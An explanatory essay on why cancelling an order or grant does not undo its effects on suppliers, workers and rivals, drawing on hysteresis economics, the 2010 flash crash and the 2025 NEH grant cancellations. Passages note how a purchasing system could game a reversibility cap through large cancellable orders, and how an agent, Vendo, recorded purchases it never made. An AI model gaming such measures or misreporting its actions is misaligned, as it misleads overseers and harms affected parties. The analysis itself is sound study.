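# Reversing an Allocation and Undoing Its Effects on Other Actors

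## What is the difference between reversing an allocation and undoing its effects?

An allocation is a decision about where money, orders or capacity go, such as a purchase order, a research grant or a block of factory time. The allocator, meaning whoever makes that decision, may be a person, an organisation or an AI system. Allocators can often reverse their decisions. A buyer can cancel an order, an investor can claw back funds, and an agency can reinstate a grant it cancelled. A reversal usually puts the allocator back roughly where it started, but suppliers, workers, customers and competitors have had time to react and may not return to where they were. This difference matters for AI policy because a common proposal would let AI systems that control budgets act freely where someone can reverse their decisions, and require human approval where no one can.

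In an invented case, an AI purchasing system at a manufacturer orders $10 million of a component. It pays a deposit, and the contract lets the buyer cancel at no charge for 90 days. The supplier lacks the capacity for an order this size, so it buys a $4 million machine that would resell for $1 million, hires 50 people and turns away another buyer. A competitor of the manufacturer cannot get the same component and closes a production line. On day 80 the purchasing system cancels, and the supplier returns the deposit.

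| Who, and what | Position on day 80, compared with no order at all |
|---|---|
| Allocator: deposit | Back in full: $0 |
| Allocator: order | No remaining obligation: $0 |
| Supplier: machine | $3 million lost on resale |
| Supplier: staff | Costs of hiring, training and letting people go |
| Supplier: other buyer | Profit missing from the order it refused |
| The 50 workers | Jobs gone; some may have left other jobs to take them |
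| Competitor | A closed line, unless it would have closed anyway |

The first two rows are the allocator's ledger, the record of its own money, assets and obligations, and they add up to zero. The rows below them show other people's losses, which total at least $3 million even without a figure for the jobs, the lost customer or the closed line.

That $3 million is a sunk cost, meaning that the supplier cannot recover it by selling or redeploying what it bought. The loss is this large only if the supplier has no better use for the machine than to sell it. If it soon found new customers, it would lose less. Some of the other effects are gains. The buyer that the supplier turned away presumably went to another firm, which gained a sale, and the 50 workers earned wages for some weeks. A full account would include all these gains and losses, which would cancel out only by coincidence.

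The machine is worth $1 million whether or not the supplier should have waited until the 90 days ran out. That question affects who ought to pay for the loss.

A ledger-only measure of reversibility counts only what the allocator could not recover. By that measure, the $10 million order is perfectly reversible. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives a small example from technical work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as placing orders). It describes an agent that shops online for a user and can cancel an order before it ships or return the item afterwards. Cancelling costs 1 unit and returning costs 10, and the difficulty of undoing a purchase is the total cost of the steps the agent takes to undo it. That total leaves out what the seller spends on packing and restocking, which hardly matters for a pair of shoes.

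### The counterfactual baseline

The residual effect of a reversed allocation is the difference between others' actual state after the reversal and a counterfactual baseline. That baseline is the state they would have been in by now had the allocator never made the allocation, and it would be wrong to use their state on the day before the order instead.

Let V(0) be the value of a party's position just before the order, and V(80) its value on day 80, after the cancellation. Let V\*(80) be the value it would have had on day 80 with no order. A before-and-after comparison gives V(80) − V(0), while the residual effect is V(80) − V\*(80). The two differ by V\*(80) − V(0), the change that would have occurred without the order.

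Suppose the competitor's line was worth $2 million to its owner before the order and nothing once it closed. A before-and-after comparison attributes a $2 million loss to the order. But if the line was already losing its main customer and would have shut by day 60 anyway, the residual effect is zero. If there was a 50% chance of that, the expected residual effect is a $1 million loss.

Using the earlier date as the baseline can also hide losses. Before the order, the supplier had no contract with the buyer it later refused, and it still has none on day 80. Comparing the two dates therefore shows no loss, even though the supplier would have been filling a profitable order by day 80 if it had accepted that buyer.

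AI safety researchers faced the same choice in designing penalties for side effects, the changes an AI agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes a starting-state baseline, the world as it was when the agent began, from an inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The starting-state baseline works well when the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise it also penalizes the agent for irreversible changes it did not cause. *Low impact agency* (2023) calls the result the interference problem, in which the agent has an incentive to force the world back to its initial state, overriding everyone else acting in it. For example, a purchasing system under such a penalty could improve its score by keeping a competitor's failing production line running.

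The problem also arose when Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways of undoing changes that AI agents make to files and databases. In some tests, an agent created a database table and another user then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the other user's row.

*Low impact agency* points out that once an agent has done something with large effects, following the inaction baseline means reversing as much as possible, however much harm the reversal does. By day 80 the supplier has a machine on the floor and 50 people on the payroll, and would much prefer the order to stand. The inaction baseline is therefore a way to measure an allocation's remaining effects, but a poor rule for deciding whether to cancel. That decision should rest on a comparison between cancelling now and not cancelling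 now.

Researchers also have a version of this second comparison, called the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Applied to the cancellation, it would count the supplier's lost profit on the whole $10 million contract against the system. That sum differs from the residual effect of having ordered at all, and is probably larger. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), this baseline also removes every incentive for an agent to counteract the results of its earlier actions, and some of that counteracting is desirable. In the paper's example, an agent has left a door open and could go back to close it before the wind knocks over a vase. A buyer that has begun to doubt its order is in much the same position if it can still warn the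 supplier before the machine arrives.

Nobody observes the counterfactual, so if it is the baseline, any figure for a residual effect is an estimate. This is a real drawback compared with using the day before the order, for which there are at least records.

### Why reversibility appeals as a limit on AI systems

The case for reversible allocations starts from the fact that AI agents make mistakes and people cannot check everything they do. On this reasoning, people should save their limited attention for the mistakes that cannot be reversed. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, gives companies guidance along these lines. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It recommends checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as a high-stakes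 or irreversible one. The revised version, issued later in 2026, adds that people who have to approve everything tire of the alerts and begin to trust the machine too readily.

Some organisations already consider whether an action can be undone when deciding how to handle it. IMDA describes Dayos, an automation company that handed its internal IT requests to an AI agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review it. Waghmare and Sufi grade an agent's possible actions on a five-step scale of reversibility. The software gate they built asks for human approval by default in the three least reversible classes and leaves the other two to the user's existing rules.

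Staged execution applies the idea to a single large commitment by splitting it into steps, with a chance to stop after each one. The purchasing system might order $2.5 million of the component and wait to see how the first delivery goes before ordering more. If the supplier can fill the first lot with the machines it has, stopping there leaves few effects to undo. But if the supplier has heard that $10 million is on the way and buys the new machine at once, the steps protect only the allocator.

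In schemes like these, the label "reversible" decides which actions go ahead without review. If a free cancellation right is enough to earn that label, the $10 million order goes through unreviewed. IMDA's revised framework warns that an agent's changes may be hard to reverse if they trigger "downstream obligations", such as a contract or a sale. That would cover an order the buyer cannot cancel, but it is less clear that it would cover one the buyer can cancel for free, since the supplier's spending on a machine is not an obligation of the buyer's.

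### AI systems that already hold budgets

In November 2026 Amazon added AI agents to AWS Marketplace, its online store for business software. Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that a company can give an agent a budget and set rules for which purchases go to a person. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president in charge, said that customers who are comfortable with a category of product can let agents buy in it "100% independently". In his example, an agent building a website needs a sign-in service, so it picks a vendor, starts a free trial and perhaps pays for a month. He defends the arrangement on grounds of speed, but it surely also helps that a month's subscription is easy to cancel.

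The sums are still modest. An executive at Vanta, a compliance company that works with Amazon on the service, told Shao that he expects agents to take over small, frequent purchases, but that a person will always be involved in deals of seven figures and up. Even so, a supplier that receives thousands of small orders will plan its capacity around the total, and if the agents placing them run on similar software, they may well cancel at the same time. Some systems already deal with suppliers on that scale. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites the website of Pactum, which sells a negotiating agent, for the statement that Walmart has used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers.

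In April 2026, the startup Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of a little over $21,000. Brooks (2026) reported in *The barista is human* that Mona opened accounts with wholesalers, ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café, and on some days bought far too much bread. An Andon employee blamed the model's limited working memory, from which old orders can disappear.

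Mona often responded to a mistake by sending suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order, according to Andon's own account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. Willison objects that the experiment takes time from people who never agreed to be part of it, and he wants a human to check any outbound action that affects others. Nobody has reported how the emails affected the suppliers. They probably lost some staff time and possibly some bread, which is trivial compared with a $4 million machine. But the café's books would not show those losses, even if every cancellation went through.

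The books themselves can be wrong. Another Andon agent, Vendo, took orders from about 25 journalists at *Fortune* before a conference. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo lost track of several requests, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before. A ledger-only measure based on Vendo's notes would have been unreliable even about Vendo's own actions.

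Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) took a more cautious approach with an AI shopkeeper in the company's offices. The agent found suppliers and set prices, but it could not pay, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. It and a second agent acting as its chief executive were once ready to lock in a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January. They dropped the plan when a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. They had not yet asked suppliers for exact quotes, so no supplier had committed anything.

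The onion plan and the component order were both cancelled at no charge to the buyer, but the timing differed. A person who has to approve a purchase can stop it before any supplier reacts, whereas a cancellation right is normally used after the supplier has heard about the order and perhaps begun to spend. Reversibility is appealing as a substitute for approval because approval is slow and costly, but cancellation comes later, when other people may already have acted.

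How much this difference matters depends first on how large the residual effects are. If suppliers and workers mostly recover within weeks, the allocator's ledger is a tolerable approximation, and its simplicity makes it the better measure. The ledger could be very inaccurate if the effects outlast their cause, a pattern economists call hysteresis.

Leaving these effects out may also make a measure gameable, meaning that an allocator can improve its score by actions that worsen what the measure is meant to track. Suppose the purchasing system must ask a person before putting more than $1 million beyond recovery. A firm order for $1 million would use up the whole allowance, while a cancellable order for $10 million would use none of it, even though the larger order is the one that leads the supplier to buy a machine. Whether the system would drift towards large cancellable orders depends on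 what else it gains from them and whether anyone separately tracks the effects on other actors.

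## Why do suppliers, workers and rivals not go back when the allocation does?

Much of the economic theory of hysteresis grew out of a puzzle about the US dollar. When the dollar rose steeply in the early 1980s, American firms lost ground to foreign competitors. Conventional estimates implied that they would regain it, after a lag, once the dollar fell. Many businesspeople doubted this, and Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, set out a model in which the losses could persist. Foreign firms that had already paid to build distribution networks and a reputation in the US would find it worth staying when the dollar fell. American firms that had abandoned a market might not find it worth the cost of returning.

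A large order affects a supplier much as a strong dollar affected foreign firms. It raises what the supplier can earn for a while, and cancelling the order removes the increase.

### Sunk costs

Suppose a year's output costs a firm 100 in wages, materials and other running costs, and setting up costs another 200. At 10% interest, that 200 costs 20 a year, so a firm outside the market enters if it expects a price above 120. Once it has entered, it leaves only if the price falls below 100, because it can't recover the 200 by leaving. At any price in between, no firm enters or leaves.

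Suppose an allocation raises the price from 110 to 125, and a reversal brings it back to 110. A new firm enters at 125. At 110 it earns 10 a year over its running costs, which is worth 100 in total at 10% interest. It probably regrets spending 200 to enter, but it still does better by staying, so the market has one more firm than before the allocation. A temporary fall in price has the opposite effect and leaves the market with one firm fewer. If a big buyer moves its orders elsewhere and the price drops from 110 to 95, an established firm that expects 95 to last will close. When the buyer comes back and the price returns to 110, reopening would cost 200 for profits worth 100, so the firm stays closed.

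The component supplier is a milder case, because it can resell its $4 million machine for $1 million. Assuming the machine lasts forever, buying it makes sense if it will bring in more than $400,000 a year over running costs. Once the supplier owns it, keeping it makes sense if it will bring in more than $100,000 a year, which is the interest on the resale price. If other customers would bring in $250,000 a year, the supplier keeps a machine that it would not have bought for them. The machine is then worth $2.5 million in use, so the supplier has lost $1.5 million on it, half of what it would lose by selling.

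Hysteresis can occur even when firms know that a price is temporary. In the model in Baldwin's (1988) *Hysteresis in Import Prices*, firms know in advance how long a shock will last, and some still enter during it and stay afterwards. With the numbers above, a firm that expects a price of 150 for some years and 110 afterwards will pay the 200 if the high price lasts a little over three years. If the high price were 125, it would have to last more than eleven years. In Baldwin's terms, a shock can be large because of its size or its duration, and a small one has no lasting effect because no firm enters or leaves. A firm that entered on a correct forecast has not lost money when the price falls, but its presence is still a residual effect and may well harm its competitors.

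Baldwin also describes shocks so large that they draw in more firms than the market can support. Some firms leave when the shock passes, but more remain than before it.

Baldwin and Krugman derive the gap between entry and exit for an exchange rate that varies at random. Getting into the market costs N, staying in for another period costs M, and N is larger. Let Y(E) be a firm's operating profit at exchange rate E. Let V₁ be the present value of starting the next period inside the market, and V₀ the present value of starting it outside. A firm outside enters if Y(E) − N + V₁ is greater than V₀, and a firm inside stays if Y(E) − M + V₁ is greater than V₀. At the entry rate E₁ and the exit rate E₀ the two sides are equal, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

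Y(E₁) − Y(E₀) = N − M.

A firm needs a higher profit to enter a market than to stay in it, and the difference is the extra cost of entering over staying. If entering cost no more than staying, there would be no difference, and imports would depend only on the current exchange rate.

Baldwin and Krugman find that the gap can persist across a whole economy, even though some industry might be expected always to be close to entering or leaving. If industries differ mainly in how competitive their foreign firms are, there is a range of exchange rates within which no foreign firm enters or leaves any industry. A rate outside the range brings foreign firms into new industries or drives them out of old ones, and they do not move back when the rate returns to normal.

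The paper ends by letting the exchange rate adjust. After a temporary overvaluation, the currency settles at a persistently lower level, which is enough to balance the country's trade again but not to regain the lost markets, so some exporters do not recover.

### Waiting to see

Firms often move later than these thresholds suggest. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they wait to invest until the price is well above full cost, and then operate at a loss for long periods before closing. He explains this by comparing an investment to a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later at a set price. When the future is uncertain, it can be worth keeping the option open to see what happens.

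Suppose the price will move up or down by 20 next year, with equal chances, and then stay there. At a price of 120 today, entering now has an expected value of zero. Waiting is worth about 91, because the firm can enter if the price rises to 140 and keep its 200 if it falls to 100. Entering now is better than waiting only if today's price is above about 137. A firm already in the market has a similar reason to delay leaving. It will accept a loss of up to about 17 for one year in the hope of a recovery, so it closes only if the price is below about 83. Uncertainty therefore widens the range of prices at which firms neither enter nor leave from 100–120 to roughly 83–137.

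This can make a reversal easier or harder. A rise to 125 no longer brings in a new firm, so a supplier that doubts an order will last may make no changes that later need undoing. But once firms have moved, only a much larger change will move them back.

The option argument has limits. According to *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a more general treatment of the model, the gap tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty firms face. Weeds (1999), in *Reverse Hysteresis*, models a research project with unpredictable results and finds that a firm may abandon it quickly as its prospects worsen, sometimes while it could still expect a profit. If research groups behave the same way, a short interruption in funding could end projects even though a factory would have survived a similar dip.

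### Partners, queues and rivals

In these models every firm sells at the market price. But a supplier that has bought a machine specific to one buyer's part depends on that buyer. Suppose the $10 million order costs $5.5 million to fill, plus $4 million for a machine that the job wears out. The supplier expects a profit of $500,000. Once it has bought the machine, its only alternative to filling the order is to sell the machine for $1 million, so it would accept any price above $6.5 million. A buyer that can cancel for free can therefore demand a price cut of up to $3.5 million.

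Economists call this the hold-up problem. The supplier can lose most of its investment even if the buyer never cancels, and the buyer would record a saving. A supplier that foresees this may refuse to buy the machine or insist on a cancellation fee. If the buyer does cancel, the machine is of little use to anyone else, but most of the loss disappears if the same buyer returns before the supplier has sold the machine.

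Jobs and customer relationships are also hard to restore because the other party has usually made new arrangements. Some of the 50 people hired for the order left other jobs, and their former employers have since filled the posts. Their knowledge of their old firms' equipment and customers is worth little elsewhere, and economists who study displaced workers have found that such breaks can lower earnings for years. The buyer that the supplier turned away has tested another firm's parts and perhaps adapted its own product to them. It would now want a discount to switch back, even if it originally preferred the first supplier. Baldwin suspects that the demand side may matter even more than sellers' sunk costs, because customers who try a product during a shock still know about it afterwards.

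A simpler case is a rival buyer losing its place in a queue. If the $10 million order takes a factory's last free weeks before the summer, the rival has to book for the autumn or go elsewhere. Cancelling a week before production begins frees those weeks, but by then the rival has no materials ready and may have signed with another factory. The slot goes to whoever can use it at short notice, or stays empty. Cancelling can hurt the allocator too, because it joins the back of the queue if it changes its mind again.

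Rivals may even choose an investment because they cannot take it back. In a 1980 article on how established firms deter newcomers, Dixit described a firm that builds capacity before a newcomer decides whether to enter. Once the firm has paid for the capacity, it will produce at any price above its running cost. The newcomer would also have to pay for capacity, so it expects a price too low to cover its costs and stays out. In the earlier example, the established firm is willing to produce at 110 and the newcomer needs 120. If the established firm could get its money back by shrinking, its threat to keep producing would be much weaker.

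A competitor that hears of the $10 million component order may think the manufacturer is starting to expand and build capacity to preempt it. That capacity remains after the manufacturer cancels the order, and the manufacturer will have to compete with it if it tries to expand later.

Information can't be returned, and it has no resale value to recover. The supplier learned something from the order about the manufacturer's next product and how much the manufacturer would pay. Competitors may conclude from the cancellation that demand is weak and cut their own plans. In financial markets, trades that leave a trader's holding unchanged overall can still move prices, partly because other people learn from the trades or think they do. Some of what these actors learn is useful to them.

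### When the reversal is itself a shock

People often respond to one deal by making another, and reversing only the first can leave them worse off than if both had stood. This happened to some traders when US exchanges cancelled trades on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash".

Shortly after 2:30 p.m. on May 6, 2010, share prices, already down on the day, fell by more than another 5% within minutes and then recovered. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), an initial account by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their price at 2:40. Others fell much further, some to one cent. Kiplinger's *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?* gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares sold for $40 at 2:45, a penny soon afterwards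 and $41 within minutes.

The exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices more than 60% away from the security's 2:40 price. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities but let many more trades at badly depressed prices stand.

Cancelling trades presumably relieved anyone who had sold Accenture for a penny, but it could hurt a firm that had both bought and sold. Suppose a stock stood at $40 before the fall, and a firm bought 1,000 shares at $15 and sold them a minute later at $20, making $5,000 and leaving it with no shares. The exchange cancels the purchase because its price was 62.5% below the starting price, but lets the sale stand because its price was only 50% below. The firm now owes 1,000 shares that it does not have, and if it buys them at $40 it loses $20,000.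 It had made the sale as a hedge, to offset the risk of the purchase that the exchange then cancelled.

During the crash, firms whose automated systems had paused had to decide what to do next. The regulators' final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), lists among their considerations the risk that exchanges might later break their trades and leave them with an unintended one-sided position. The prospect of a reversal therefore gave firms a reason to stay out while prices were falling and buyers were scarce. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* objects that firms which help to halt a fall by buying face a good chance of losing those trades in the following days. The preliminary report called for more consistent and predictable procedures for breaking trades. If firms knew the threshold, they could at least work out beforehand which of their trades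 might be broken.

### How large the effects are

Baldwin tested his model on the dollar's rise and fall. If the strong dollar had drawn in foreign sellers who then stayed, competition should have kept US import prices lower than foreign costs would previously have predicted. The change should also have begun in the early 1980s, while the dollar was still rising. Baldwin used quarterly prices of non-oil imports from 1975 to early 1987 and allowed for a single shift in their relationship to costs. Measuring costs by foreign wholesale prices, he found import prices roughly 7% to 17% lower than the old relationship implied, depending on when he assumed the shift occurred. These data also fit a shift during the dollar's rise better than one at its peak.

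Other versions of the test were less favourable to Baldwin's model. When he used labour costs per unit of output as the measure of costs, only 2 of 16 estimates showed a significant shift. He also found little sign of the change he expected in how import volumes respond to prices. He accepts that something unrelated to his model may have caused the shift in prices. If he is right about the cause, the lasting effect was a loss for American producers and a gain for their customers.

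Campa (2000), in *Exchange Rates and Trade*, followed a sample of about 2,200 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 1997. Between September 1992 and May 1993 the peseta's official rate fell by 20% against other major European currencies, which made exporting more attractive. Even so, few firms started or stopped exporting. In an average year about 95% of exporters were still exporting a year later, and about 90% of the other firms still were not. Past exporting strongly predicted present exporting even after Campa allowed for size, industry, foreign ownership and other lasting differences that might make exporting suit some firms better than others. Sunk entry costs would produce this pattern.

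The effect on total trade was small. Campa estimates that a 10% fall in the peseta raises exports by 7.7%, but firms that start to export contribute only about 1.5 percentage points of that. The rest comes from existing exporters selling more, and they can presumably sell less again if the currency recovers. New exporters are mostly small, and in all but one year they accounted for less than 1% of total exports. Their share of the response is larger among small firms, reaching 37% in the quarter of the sample with the lowest domestic sales.

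Campa's estimate is only indirect evidence about reversals. The peseta stayed low after the devaluations, so he could see how many firms moved but not how many would have stayed after a return to the old rate. He also found some persistence in the amounts that existing exporters sold, so part of their response might have lasted too. Dixit's theory predicts that uncertainty about the exchange rate widens the gap between entry and exit, but Campa found no sign of this.

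Spain was already well integrated into world markets. Campa cites research on Colombia, Mexico and Morocco in which new exporters contributed a great deal to the export booms of the 1980s, although some of those countries were also reforming their trade policies at the time. Hysteresis therefore seems common among individual firms, but we can't assume that it dominates the response of a whole market. A market's total can also recover because new firms replace the old ones, even if a supplier that closed never reopens.

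### When others do go back

Low sunk costs make a return more likely. If the firm in the first example could resell its 200 investment for 150, it would leave at any price below 115, so the gap between its entry and exit prices would shrink from 20 to 5. Similarly, a supplier that fills an order with rented or general-purpose machines can give them up after a cancellation and lose little.

An order is also easier to reverse if the supplier has spare capacity when it arrives. A supplier with idle machines and staff can take on the work without buying equipment, hiring people or turning away another customer, and if the order is cancelled, they go back to being idle. Once workers and machines have moved to fill an order, reversing it is easier when other firms are busy, because laid-off workers find jobs sooner and used machines sell for more. The easiest order to reverse would therefore go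 to a supplier with spare capacity in an economy where most other firms are short of workers and equipment.

The sooner an allocation is reversed, the less time others have to act on it. If the purchasing system cancels on day 2 instead of day 80, the supplier has probably not yet bought the machine, and the competitor has not closed its line. How soon the reversal must come depends on how quickly the others react. The flash crash lasted about 20 minutes, and the exchanges cancelled the trades after the market closed, but firms had already hedged them. Most suppliers still take days or weeks to respond to an order, but if they let software buy materials as soon as an order arrives, even a same-day cancellation could be too late.

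## What happened to people and projects when cancelled funding was restored?

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and public programmes. An AI system had helped choose which grants to cancel. Thirteen months later a court ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations. Here the damage came from removing an allocation that the reversal restores, so the counterfactual baseline is where the grantees would be by now if their grants had continued.

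### How ChatGPT helped to choose the grants

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant made under President Biden high, medium or low for its connection with DEI, or "N/A" if they saw none. In March two members of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, took over the review. Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how one of them, Justin Fox, submitted the short description of each N/A grant to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No" and gave a brief explanation. Fox did this for 1,162 descriptions, according to the *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion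 for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the groups that sued.

The words "relate at all" allowed even a very slight connection to count, and the prompt had no option for unclear cases. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities to change their building codes. It explained that the industry had influenced local officials and added the tag "#DEI".

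Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications, NEH's assessments of them or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's description, its size and whether any money was still outstanding. On the day the two men first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent the leaders a list of 1,295 grants on which the government still had about $322 million to pay, and noted that this money could "presumably be clawed back". The two men could not have learned from what they looked at whether a grantee had taken unpaid leave, hired staff or turned down other funding.

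It is hard to say how many grants ended because of ChatGPT's answers. According to ACLS, Fox combined the answers with the staff ratings to make a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. He and Cavanaugh then also cancelled most of the roughly 400 others that neither NEH staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. They ended 1,477 grants and kept about 40, so a grant that got a "No" would probably have ended anyway. Cavanaugh testified that no DEI grant could go on the list to keep, so a "Yes" removed a grant's small chance of being kept. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked the two men to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but they refused. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales.

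The government argued that the cancellations lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced discretionary spending. According to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026), the government also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected these arguments and ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government has appealed.

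### Withdrawing the notice, paying the money, restarting the work

Grantees may still have no money after their termination notices are withdrawn, and they may no longer have a project when the money arrives. In the NEH case, the gaps between these events have been long.

The first legal reversal came in July 2025, when McMahon suspended the cancellations while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that she did not order NEH to pay, because she believed such an order had to come from the Court of Federal Claims. But she barred NEH from awarding the money to anyone else. Without that ban, a later reversal might have required NEH to find new money or take back the original money from a second group of grantees who had also begun to rely on it.

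McMahon noted in her final ruling of 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were still in effect more than nine months later. The ruling ordered the government to rescind the termination notices but did not require it to pay any grant funds immediately.

NEH then invited applications. *Reinstatements of Terminated Awards Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which NEH published on 17 June, tells grantees to submit a form about whether they still intend to do the project, have the people for it and can finish it by a new deadline. They cannot draw money until NEH issues a revised notice. NEH may refuse to reinstate a grant if the project has changed too much or the organisation cannot find qualified people. A museum that lost its specialist because of the cancellation and cannot find a qualified replacement could therefore lose the grant permanently, although NEH says it will try to resolve such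 problems first.

NEH also warned that reinstating everyone could take several months because it had many awards to process and few staff. Cancelling the grants had taken a few days, but in June 2025 the agency laid off about two-thirds of its employees, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California.

The government filed its appeal on 6 July 2026. On 24 July, Veltman (2026) reported in *NEH announces $41M in new grants* that it was still unclear when the restored money would reach grantees. In August McMahon ordered that 2.5% of the money be reserved for possible legal fees. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for 15%, but she reasoned that any money held back would be unavailable for the humanities. The case was still open in late August, the latest date Clearinghouse covers. Grantees had until 30 November to apply for reinstatement without special permission. Neither Clearinghouse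 nor NEH's guidance reports how many grants were reinstated or paid, or how many projects restarted, so the result for most grantees is unknown.

### What the offer restores

NEH's offer is generous with time. Every reinstated project gets three months to restart, plus an extension that depends on how long the grant had left when it ended. A grant with four months or less to run gets seven months in total, and one with five to twelve months gets fifteen. If more than a year remained, the extension equals the length of the interruption. A grant that lay inactive for 16 months and came back at the end of August 2026 would therefore run for another 19 months, to the end of March 2028. (NEH's own worked example gives November 2027, apparently a slip in the arithmetic.)

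NEH's *Restarting Your Project* limits grantees to the remaining balance of their original award. They can claim for work they did during the interruption if the grant would have covered it. This helps a university that could afford to keep a project going without knowing whether anyone would repay it, but a small museum that had to stop gets nothing extra for the cost of restarting.

Grantees may keep the money NEH paid them to cover the cost of shutting down their projects. But those payments came out of the same award, so a project that claimed them appears to restart with less. Suppose a museum had $100,000 left and spent $15,000 of it on ending contracts and storing equipment. It would now have $85,000 for the same work and would have to recruit a team again.

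According to NEH's *Award Reinstatement Instructions*, awards that were still pending or at the offer stage in April 2025 do not qualify for reinstatement. An applicant who had begun to plan around an offer may have lost as much as someone whose grant had formally started.

### What grantees had arranged around the money

The losses that remain after funding is restored depend largely on what people spent or gave up because they expected the grant to continue. McMahon summarises the accounts of several scholars who sued. One of them, William Goldstein, was writing a biography of the playwright and activist Larry Kramer and had received $50,000 of his $60,000 grant. If he kept writing, a late payment of the last $10,000 would make up for most of his loss.

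Elizabeth Kadetsky's case is harder to repair. Her $60,000 grant was for a book on a temple theft and the antiquities trade, and she says NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university to write it. The grant was to cover the year from May 2025 but was cancelled four weeks before that year began. The year was over by the time of the ruling, so she would presumably have to arrange leave again. Nicole Jenkins also arranged a year's leave and gave up other fellowships and research opportunities. Those fellowships have presumably gone to other people.

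Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship he had won at the Massachusetts Historical Society when the $30,000 of NEH money it depended on was cancelled. He says he had turned down other major work. Reinstating the grant would return the money to the society, but Jasperse would benefit only if the society could still offer him a place and he could still take it.

The plaintiffs' own accounts describe what the scholars had given up before anyone offered to reinstate their grants. They are good evidence of how people rely on a grant, but not of how well anyone recovered.

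The state humanities councils, which pass NEH money on to local groups and have challenged their own cuts in a separate lawsuit, provide a little more evidence about what happened afterwards. California Humanities came closest to an easy restart. NEH withdrew the council's termination in mid-2025, after about three months, and the council planned to pay all its outstanding grants in full. Full payment would not necessarily revive every project, though. Rick Noguchi of California Humanities told KQED that some groups might have paused or cancelled their projects in the meantime.

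Wyoming Humanities lost an $850,000 grant that made up about 80% of its budget, and its staff fell from six to two. In January 2026 a new budget law continued NEH's funding. According to Wyoming Public Media's *Trump funds NEH again* (2026), the council's director, Chloé Flagg, said this did not mean a return to how things had been. The council had already budgeted for the year without federal money and did not yet know how much it would get or on what conditions.

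That caution makes the effect of the original cancellation hard to isolate. In July 2026 many state councils were still waiting for money, and the administration's proposed 2027 budget would abolish NEH, as Veltman reported. A director might well decide against hiring four people for those reasons alone, even if the 2025 cancellation had done no lasting damage. Some of what looks like hysteresis in Wyoming may be a sensible response to the risk of another cut.

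### Medical research grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, also cancelled many grants, including 2,291 that ended in 2025 by the count of Oliveira and colleagues (2026). In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that the termination of hundreds of grants was illegal and ordered NIH to restore the funding for some of them (Waldman, 2025). In August the Supreme Court suspended the part of the ruling that had undone the terminations. A majority thought that claims over grant money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, the court to which McMahon had left the question of payment.

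The number of restored NIH grants depends on the starting group and the date of the count. The 2,291 grants are a total for the whole year, the ruling dealt with hundreds, and the order to restore funding covered only some of those. A count from July 2025 would also include grants that lost the protection of the court's order in August. Two accurate counts could therefore differ widely. The NEH case suggests that they could also differ if one measures withdrawn notices and the other measures payments.

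In 2026, STAT, a health and medicine news organisation, surveyed nearly 1,000 researchers. Of those whose grants had been cut or delayed, 35% said their funding had been fully restored by the end of 2025. That figure can't be applied to the 2,291 cancelled grants, because it covers only the people who answered and includes delays as well as cuts. It also counts a researcher who got back 90% of a grant the same as one who got nothing.

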